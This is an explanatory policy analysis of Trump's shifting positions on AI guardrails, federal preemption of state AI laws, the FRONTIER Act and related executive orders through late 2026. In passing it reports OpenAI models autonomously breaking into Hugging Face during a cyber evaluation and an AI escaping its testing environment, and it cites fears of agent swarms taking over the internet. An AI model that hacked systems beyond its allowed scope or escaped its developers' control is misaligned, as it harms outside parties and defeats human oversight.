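# Trump's November 2026 remarks on AI guardrails compared with his earlier stance on AI rules and state preemption

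## Who can make AI rules in the United States, and where things stood in November 2026

On 8 November 2026, President Donald Trump told the CBS programme "60 Minutes" that he did not mind guardrails on artificial intelligence. Democrats had won both houses of Congress five days earlier. Trump had previously opposed broad federal limits on AI companies and had also tried to stop the states from setting limits. These positions are separate, because a politician can want strict AI rules but want only Washington to write them. Judging how far Trump moved in November therefore requires asking whether he changed his view on how strict AI rules should be, and whether he changed his view on which government should make them.

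### Statutes, executive orders and state laws

Rules for AI companies can come from three places. Congress can pass a statute, which the president signs or vetoes. The president can issue an executive order, which instructs the federal agencies under him. Any state can pass a law for companies that do business there.

A valid act of Congress overrides a state law that conflicts with it, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". An executive order binds the people who work for the president, but it cannot override a state law on its own.

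On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, Charlie Bullock (2025) explained that the order did not cancel the states' AI laws or even purport to, although some headlines gave that impression. Trump could, however, give instructions to his own officials. For instance, he told the Attorney General to form a team to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered "onerous".

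Neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president the power to preempt state AI rules by executive order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote much the same in an X post included in WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. He added that Congress "could, theoretically" preempt state rules through legislation.

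A federal regulation can displace state law, though an executive order cannot, as Rik Sehgal (2026) told the Vermont legislature in *AI Executive Order Presentation*. So a president might displace state law indirectly, by ordering an agency to write a regulation. But an agency can regulate only where Congress has given it authority, and Bullock doubted that existing federal regulations displaced many of the state laws Trump wanted gone.

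### What preemption is

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express and implied preemption. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute or an agency writes it into a regulation. It is implied when a court infers it from the structure and purpose of the federal law. A court may conclude that federal rules leave no room for state regulation in a field, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. Or it may find that the state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

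In all of these cases, judges ask what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare, but it has not done so consistently. A vaguely worded AI statute would probably lead to long litigation.

The arguments for and against preemption are much older than AI. Supporters want uniform national rules for companies that sell nationwide, and they cite the expertise that federal agencies can develop. Opponents reply that states can test different policies, that citizens have more influence over a state government than over the federal government, and that state courts compensate injured people where federal rules have gaps.

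A federal standard here means one set of national AI rules, which may or may not preempt state laws. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can forbid states to add to its rules. Politicians often do not say which they mean, sometimes on purpose. Bullock complained that "federal framework" and similar phrases had become a euphemism for preemption, because a national AI policy is much more popular than a ban on state ones. He cited Trump's December order as an example because he thought it aimed mainly to remove state laws, not to create federal rules. His reading does not fit every call for a federal standard, and it fits the main bipartisan bill of 2026 rather poorly.

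### A state law and the bill that would displace it

California's SB 53 was the first law in the country on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly requires disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly put the deadline for an incident report at 15 days and noted that the bill set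 no particular standard for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risk of a disaster, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the state does not specify how well it must manage that risk.

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would displace much of this. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid any state to "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. If Congress passed it, a company whose model had escaped its control would report to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, and California could no longer require its own report.

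That is express preemption, though a lawyer for California might argue that a duty dating from 2025 is not "new". The sponsors' intention is clear enough, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The clause has no effect until the bill becomes law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in early September.

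The bill would take regulation of frontier AI away from the states and impose stricter federal requirements. Obernolte and Trahan had earlier circulated a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's provisions on frontier models closely tracked the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. California's law, by comparison, leaves developers to describe their own precautions. Penalties under the bill would run up to $1 million per violation per day.

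### What "guardrails" can cover

The word "guardrails" has no fixed legal meaning. Here it stands for any rule or safeguard meant to limit harm from AI, which takes in some very different things:

- testing before release, to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems before customers get hold of it;
- incident reporting, so that officials hear about a theft of a model or a loss of control over one;
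- a required means of shutdown, which might be a switch that the developer has to build in or a power for officials to order a system stopped;
- legal liability, which settles who pays when an AI system does damage;
- protection of children, through age checks, parental controls or limits on sexual content and content that promotes self-harm.

Hardly anyone supports or opposes everything on the list, and the FRONTIER Act is itself a mixture. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. But the bill would also limit liability by making the licensed bodies that assess the largest developers immune from nearly all lawsuits if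 a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. It would leave states free to protect minors as they see fit.

Republicans in Congress disagreed about what to put in a national law. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote a version with strict safeguards for children. The 260-page House draft had none, and a spokesperson for Obernolte said that he wanted to deal with the subject in separate legislation, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reported. Trump made a similar distinction in his December order, asking his advisers for a proposal to preempt state AI laws but telling them to spare lawful state protections for children.

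### From July to November 2026

On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were behind a break-in reported the week before by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Kyle Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but was struck that the models had carried out the break-in autonomously.

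When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days later, one of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the case of an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Some Republicans were therefore using the word "guardrails" approvingly more than three months before Trump did on "60 Minutes".

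In September the heads of two rival AI companies asked for a slower pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave two reasons in an essay published on 12 September: AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. This was one person's forecast, and the Hugging Face attack was far smaller. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with Amodei that same weekend. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote, and he wanted the government to help with international coordination. Josh Boak (2026) reported both statements, and Trump's rejection of them on 14 September, in the Associated Press article *Trump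 dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*.

Public opinion was closer to the company heads' view than to the president's. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. This result doesn't show which policies people wanted, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want federal rules, state rules or just fewer data centres. Boak described AI as a political liability for Trump before the midterm elections because many voters opposed new data centres, feared for jobs and worried about their children's education.

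On 3 November the Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. That gave them the power to investigate the administration, bargain over spending, block nominees and write bills. But Carl Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cautioned that the result did not automatically reverse any executive policy, and he saw no single Democratic mandate on AI. Trump's orders and the state laws he had tried to remove all stayed in place. The new Congress would not sit until January 2027, and Trump could sign or veto any AI bill it passed in the two years after that.

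## What Trump said about AI on "60 Minutes" on 8 November 2026

Ross Douthat, who had joined "60 Minutes" that season, interviewed Trump three days after the Republicans lost the House and the Senate, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). CBS broadcast the interview on Sunday 8 November and published two transcripts that evening, one of the programme as aired and a longer one of the whole conversation. Besides AI, the introduction to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) lists the midterms, Trump's possible successors, the Iran war, immigration and allegations of corruption as subjects.

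Douthat had strong views on AI. *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut* (Gilmour, 2026) reported that he ended his first programme in September by telling viewers that "no story looms larger" than AI's rapid development. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) summarised his question to Trump as whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. The question presented risk as something to accept in order to win a race, and Trump answered in the same terms.

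### Guardrails, on one condition

"I don't mind guardrails," Trump said, "but I don't want to put us in a deep second position." The quote is from *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive* (Yildirim, 2026), a report for the technology site Gizmodo.

In the first half, Trump says only that he doesn't mind guardrails, which commits him to very little. He isn't asking for any, though presumably he would not veto a bill merely because it contained some. Even that was new on its face, since he had written less than eight weeks earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But he may not have been thinking of legislation. Before the election he had invited the heads of the big AI companies to the White House to sign a voluntary agreement on safety standards. That agreement is also a guardrail in the loose sense, and he was unlikely to object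 to one he had arranged himself.

The second half is a condition, but Trump didn't say how far behind China would count as "deep" or how much delay to American companies he would accept. He could cite the condition against almost any bill without contradicting himself.

If Trump applied his condition consistently, it would rule out some guardrails much sooner than others. A duty to report safety incidents takes some of a developer's staff time. Age checks for children change a product but not the research behind it. Compulsory testing could delay a release for weeks, and the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model for 45 days or more could make a company lose its lead over a rival. Trump should therefore find incident reporting and child protection the easiest to accept and a suspension power the hardest. This is an inference from his condition, and neither Reuters nor Yildirim quotes him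 making this distinction.

### A risk "not nearly as real as they talked"

Trump also said, "I think the risk is not nearly as real as they talked ..."

He probably meant people at the AI companies when he said "they". In September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said that employees there "earnestly" believed AI could kill all of humanity within a decade, and he put the chance above 10%. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out shortly afterwards. But it isn't clear from the quoted words which risk Trump had in mind. He could dismiss human extinction as far-fetched and still take AI-assisted hacking seriously, and the two risks call for different rules.

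His two claims also have different implications for policy. There is less reason to regulate if the risk is exaggerated, but if it is real and manageable, a lot depends on who manages it and with what powers. People who favour strict AI laws often think the risk is manageable because they expect those laws to manage it. Trump was thinking of law enforcement instead.

### The executive who was told to get ready for jail

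As an example, Trump told Douthat that "somebody was reported to us to be doing something bad with AI" and that his administration had called this person with a warning. *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the warning as "get ready to go to jail. Please give your wife a kiss goodnight." According to Trump, the callers also asked, "Do you like the color orange?", presumably a reference to prison uniforms. When Douthat asked whether the person ran a large AI company, Trump answered, "One of the big ones." He said the executive then "totally changed everything." Trump doubted that the person had acted maliciously but said it was possible.

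Nobody had confirmed any of this by the day after the broadcast. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) called both the warning and the change in behaviour unverified. Trump did not say what the executive had done, when it happened or who made the call, and the interview identified no investigation or prosecution. IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026) noted that he offered no name, specific allegation or evidence.

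Reporters and social media users tried to identify the executive from Trump's mention of a wife and children, but Wilkins conceded that beyond a certain point this was guesswork. In September, Trump had claimed that his administration had stopped people in AI, including Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Yildirim thought it unclear whether both remarks were about the same incident, and Trump's November account does not clarify this.

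It is also unclear whether the Justice Department was involved. Trump said that "we" made the call but did not say whether department officials were on it. A listener might assume they were, because he told the story while arguing that the department could manage AI risks.

On 5 November, three days before the broadcast, the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to deal with unlawful uses of AI, including fraud by individuals or companies. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The same day, the department announced an indictment of three foreign nationals, whom it accused of using AI to pose as executives and lawyers and costing companies over $129 million since 2024. EconoTimes pointed out that the department did not connect either announcement to Trump's story.

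If the story is true, it is an example of a guardrail of sorts, because a threat of prosecution can change what an executive does. But threatening prosecution has serious gaps as a general method of managing AI risk.

One limit of relying on prosecution is that prosecutors need a crime to charge. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so prosecution suits the case indicted on 5 November. It is poorly suited to the July break-in at Hugging Face, where even the company's chief executive saw no malicious intent. Federal hacking law generally applies to people who break in knowingly or intentionally. A developer who accidentally loses control of a model may do enormous damage without committing that offence, and Trump thought the executive he described had probably meant no harm.

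Prosecutors also have to learn about the behaviour. In Trump's account, somebody "reported" it to the administration, but he didn't say who. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address this by requiring developers to report serious incidents themselves. Without such a requirement, the government depends on tips or on the company admitting to something that might put its chief executive in prison.

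Under an AI law, every company knows in advance what it must do and can challenge an official who oversteps. In Trump's story, the administration decided privately that something was "bad", threatened one executive with jail by the next morning, and got its way without charging anyone or going before a judge. That treatment is arguably harsher on the executive than anything in SB 53, but other developers would learn nothing from it about where the limits are. The story fits better with a president who wants few written rules and wide discretion to intervene than with one who wants AI companies left entirely alone.

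### Whether China has guardrails

Trump's condition depends on what rules China has, because the United States might well lose its lead if American companies had to follow rules and Chinese companies had none. According to Reuters, he told Douthat that China had no such restrictions.

Taken literally, that is false. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. Under them, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The company is also responsible for what its system produces, and the political content must be acceptable to the government. Since 1 September 2025, further rules have required services to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

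It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the 2023 measures do little to slow a race to build the most powerful systems. They are largely about controlling information, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a very capable model and test it internally without falling under them. But if Trump made this claim, he would have to make the same allowance for American proposals, many of which would hardly slow development either.

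The Chinese government was also planning more regulation. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement bound no company, but it does make China a poor example of a rival that has decided to do without rules.

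A second piece of Chinese evidence appeared on 16 November, too late for Trump to have known of it. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The essay contradicts the idea that only Americans worry about the risks Trump thought exaggerated, though it does not show that China has adopted guardrails.

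Trump himself soon spoke differently about China. On 20 November, the day after he met President Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little. Trump's remark fits the condition he gave Douthat, because rules that bind both countries need not put either behind. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that China would accept no restrictions.

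### Democrats, Congress and the states

Reuters paraphrased Trump, reporting that he "expressed openness to working with Democrats on safeguards". Yildirim also paraphrased him, describing him as willing to work with the Democrats on AI safety but not a believer in strict guardrails. Neither paraphrase shows whether Trump volunteered the idea or only agreed when Douthat raised it, and an offer would count for more than polite agreement.

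Other parts of the interview are a reason to be careful with the remark. Trump also told Douthat that his deportation policy "might be too tough", a striking concession on the issue he had built his political career on. Yet multiple officials told CBS that the administration was unlikely to scale back its crackdown on illegal immigration, according to Newsroom America's summary of the network's account. Near the end, Douthat asked whether Trump could forgive some of the people he has said he hates, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, if getting into heaven depended on it. Trump said he probably could not. He could still sign a bill that Democrats have voted for, but the interview was not uniformly conciliatory.

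The reports by Reuters, Yildirim and EconoTimes do not mention any specific safeguard or bill that Trump said he would accept. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have been an obvious bill to name. Reuters concluded that it was unclear how open he was to safeguards.

The three reports also don't mention any remark about state AI laws. Trump gave a vague answer about how strict the rules should be, but his reported remarks only hint at whether the federal government or the states should write them. He mentioned the Justice Department, where he had ordered a team in December 2025 to sue states over their AI laws, and the Democrats who were about to control Congress. These references to federal institutions are weak evidence that he still wanted the federal government in charge, because a president asked about China would talk about the federal government anyway. Working with Democrats in Congress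 could produce a law that overrides SB 53 or one that leaves it in place, and accepting guardrails is compatible with either.

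## What Trump had said about limits on AI companies

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their precautions against theft of the models, and the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to get permission or pass a test before releasing a model. No other federal rule at the time put a similar reporting duty on frontier developers in general.

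### From Biden's order to Trump's own

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order mostly undoes Biden's AI policies and places no new duties on AI companies (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. He told the agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". If an agency could not undo something immediately, it was to grant any exemptions it could in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

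Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025. The AI Action Plan was a list of recommendations to federal agencies, so it did not bind companies either. It recommended finding and repealing federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden.

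The plan included some safety work. It called for a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and for the government to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. One of its few firm requirements was that laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. On the day the plan was published, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. The White House still features both on its official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

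Trump issued his own order on the risks of advanced AI on 2 June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's, as Boak pointed out. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which it can choose together with officials. This is meant to let the operators of critical infrastructure find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

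Every step is voluntary, so a developer can legally skip the process, or take part and still release its model even if the government's tests go badly. Trump added that nothing in this section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The process would still have gaps if it were mandatory. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone design a biological weapon. The government also gets access shortly before a release, which may be too late, as the Hugging Face break-in during OpenAI's own testing suggests.

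The order's tougher language is about criminals. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. So by the summer of 2026, his federal policy was to ask developers to cooperate and to threaten prison for people who misuse their products.

### 13 and 14 September 2026

Warnings from Amodei and Altman in mid-September put this policy under pressure, because the heads of the companies were now asking for more government involvement than Trump wanted. He responded on Sunday 13 September at the Irish Open golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters, but he complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated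 Press report, noted that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Asked whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

Duster (2026), in the NPR report *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, interpreted Trump's position as "not against some guardrails". Trump told "60 Minutes" something very similar eight weeks later. Other Republicans made similar comments that weekend. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed one big meeting with the industry's leaders, though he shared Trump's worry about losing ground to China. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, expected officials to meet that week to discuss the next steps.

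On Monday, by contrast, Trump wrote in a run of posts on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reported that he called the claim that AI would take over the world "a Hoax" and himself the nation's "Hoax Buster". He also phoned in to the All-In Summit, a technology conference, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia was on stage. *Trump goes OFF THE RAILS in social media posting spree* (Reese, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the president, reported that he told that audience too that the warnings were a hoax.

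Trump's most substantive post was about the law. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, as quoted by Scribner (2026) in the Axios article *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He named no statute or agency. Taken with this claim, his boast about a strong and smart president means that a president can restrain AI companies with his existing powers and doesn't need more from Congress.

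If both statements are policy, Trump's claim on Monday that a president is the only guardrail AI needs is hard to reconcile with the "some regulation" he spoke of on Sunday. He may have changed his mind overnight, or he may have been answering a reporter loosely on Sunday and attacking Amodei on Monday. Neither statement alone is a reliable guide to his policy.

Vice President JD Vance gave a milder version the same morning. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly, but he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Trump had the same suspicion. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated.

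### The UN speech and "super intelligence"

A week later, on 21 September, Trump compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change and wrote that the AI scare was "more of a Hoax" than the climate one. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) has the whole post. He wrote that he would not "stifle Growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also promised to be careful, and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies were there for that purpose and "will rein things in if we have to".

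On 22 September he discussed AI at the United Nations General Assembly, in a 37-minute speech that also covered Iran and Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He rejected international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme" and repeated the comparison with climate change, AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). AFP added that an overwhelming scientific consensus supports the human causes of climate change, so the comparison does not help his case. The sources of the warnings also differ, because Amodei and Altman, unlike climate scientists, sell the product they warn about and would bear the cost of slowing down.

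Some headlines went further than AFP's. Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026), in *Scientific American*, left out the word "international". The omission matters because a president can refuse to let the UN supervise American companies and still sign a strict American law. Trump rejected a particular regulator in the "globalist scheme" passage. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more precise at the UN Security Council the next day, arguing that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation. He also pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and giving law enforcement tools against harmful uses.

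In the same speech Trump announced that the US government would call AI "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between that and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and on 29 September he signed an executive order adopting it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order cites no other consultation.

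The order changes what federal agencies write on their websites and in their reports, but not what any company may do. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition for Congress.

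The new name could still cause trouble for legislators. Researchers use "superintelligence" for machines that would outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, and many of them fear such machines. Under Trump's order, the term also covers spam filters. A member of Congress who wanted strict rules only for the dangerous kind would need another word for it. In October, Trump called people who refused to use the new name "THE ENEMY!", according to *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), a Talking Points Memo opinion piece by Jason Blazakis, who thought the renaming was about much more than vocabulary.

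A separate accord signed at the White House that day mattered more to the companies than the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported for Fox Business that Trump signed the order after a summit with technology executives, who signed the accord with the administration. Trump posted two pages online bearing his signature and those of six industry leaders, including Huang, Elon Musk and Amodei. Fifteen days earlier, he had mocked Amodei as someone "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

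The accord was voluntary, like the testing arrangement in the June order. On the eve of the election, Trump's policy was to encourage AI companies to regulate themselves and to leave any crimes to prosecutors.

### The case against new limits

Trump never set out his reasons in one place, but together they form an argument against new limits on AI companies. His reasons were that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, that rules slow American companies down, and that the government already has the powers to stop a company from doing something dangerous. If all of this is true, new limits would put the American lead at risk for no benefit.

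Being ahead of China does not make an AI system safe, though the claim about China is appealing because few Americans would want the Chinese government to have the most powerful AI. If a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei feared, it would matter little to the victims whether an American or a Chinese company had lost control of it. Racing may even make this more likely, as Altman warned, if each side cuts corners to keep up.

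Trump replied in Ireland that winning would itself help deal with the risks. The White House's site suggests how: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". The argument has some merit, because if most of the world runs on American models, American decisions about safety will reach much further than they otherwise would. But somebody still has to make those decisions, and the leading country can't export better standards than it has.

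Trump could instead have taken up Altman's request for international coordination and agreed on limits with China, so that neither country had to slow down alone. In September he seemed to rule this out, at least through the UN. Kratsios argued that international bodies would constrain innovation, but this is a weaker objection to rules that constrain both rivals equally. Trump seemed to change his mind in November, when he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi.

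Trump also wrote on 14 September that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised the calls for a slowdown and complained of "fear-mongering", Scribner reported. This appears to contradict Trump's claim, although China may privately welcome the calls. Guo's statement also gives supporters of a slowdown no sign that China would join one.

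Some rules slow companies down, and others hardly do. Testing takes time, but most of the delay comes from the testing itself, not from making it compulsory. In his June order, Trump invited developers to hand over their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with partners. If a delay that long would lose the race with China, it would do so whether the testing was voluntary or compulsory.

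Trump also weakened this premise by writing on 14 September that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot". A month of testing is less risky for a country with a large lead than for one with a narrow lead. His case would be stronger if he said the lead was small, though that would fit poorly with the rest of his message. He also warned against killing "the Golden Goose", and protecting the economy may be at least part of his real reason. As Boak noted, building data centres and other AI infrastructure accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, and stocks slipped that Monday on the prospect of a slower build-out.

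The administration had a better reply to the point that the companies themselves were asking for rules. Vance's "Trojan horse" refers to a familiar worry that regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors and small competitors often cannot. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, added that Altman and Amodei, who run the laboratories, could control the pace of AI without regulation. OpenAI had in fact just cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns when the executives met at the White House on 29 September, according to a photo caption in Talking Points Memo.

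Sacks's point is weaker than it looks, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival, and the danger will then come from the rival instead. This is the usual reason for a common rule, and a company can sincerely want one while being unwilling to slow down first. Vance's worry is more serious, but it is a reason to write rules carefully. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, which would be an odd way to protect them from small competitors.

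The argument depends on the claim that existing powers are enough. If they are not, the country may have to accept some delay to get the protection. Trump is right that a president has more power over AI companies than many people assume. Biden's reporting requirement for AI companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry, so Trump could try to bring back something similar without going to Congress. He can also restrict exports and decide what the government buys.

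The strongest objection is that these powers were made for other purposes. The crimes in the June order involve misuse, so they hardly cover a developer's accidents, and prosecution comes after the harm. As for "REGULATORY power", Trump had inherited one general duty to inform the government and revoked it, then declined to make his own testing scheme compulsory. He replied in his 21 September post that law enforcement would step in if it had to, which does not answer the objection.

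### What the administration did to Anthropic

Trump's administration had nonetheless restricted one AI company, Anthropic, more severely than California's SB 53 would. Boak mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models and the Pentagon's attempt to label the company's models a security risk. Scribner writes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. Neither reporter explains which legal power the administration used to hold back a model.

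The two actions are rather different. As a buyer, the Pentagon uses a supply-chain label to keep a supplier it distrusts out of military systems. The dispute behind this label began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. If anything, the label punished a company for insisting on its own guardrails. It did not protect the public from a dangerous model, so it would be misleading to count it as evidence that Trump favours AI safety rules.

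The temporary ban is closer to what people usually mean by a guardrail, since it kept an advanced model from being used. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about competition with China. Anthropic was one of the leading American developers, and a ban on its model reduces the country's lead just as a general rule would. The administration was evidently willing to accept that when it chose the case itself. Trump also seemed proud of this record, and on 14 September he cited it as a reason no new controls were needed.

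There is a reasonable argument for restricting models case by case. AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and a threshold that makes sense one year may be useless the next. Officials can restrict a single model within days and lift the restriction when the problem is solved, without restricting everyone else as a general rule would.

Without a general rule, nobody outside the administration can easily tell why Anthropic was singled out. Its chief executive had clashed with Trump repeatedly and in public. OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July, yet neither Boak nor Scribner reports a comparable ban on any of them. There may have been good technical reasons for the difference, but a general rule would require officials to state them and apply them to both companies. The FRONTIER Act's conditions for suspending a model, for instance, would limit the president as well as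 the companies, and a president who thinks of himself as the guardrail has an obvious reason to dislike the act.

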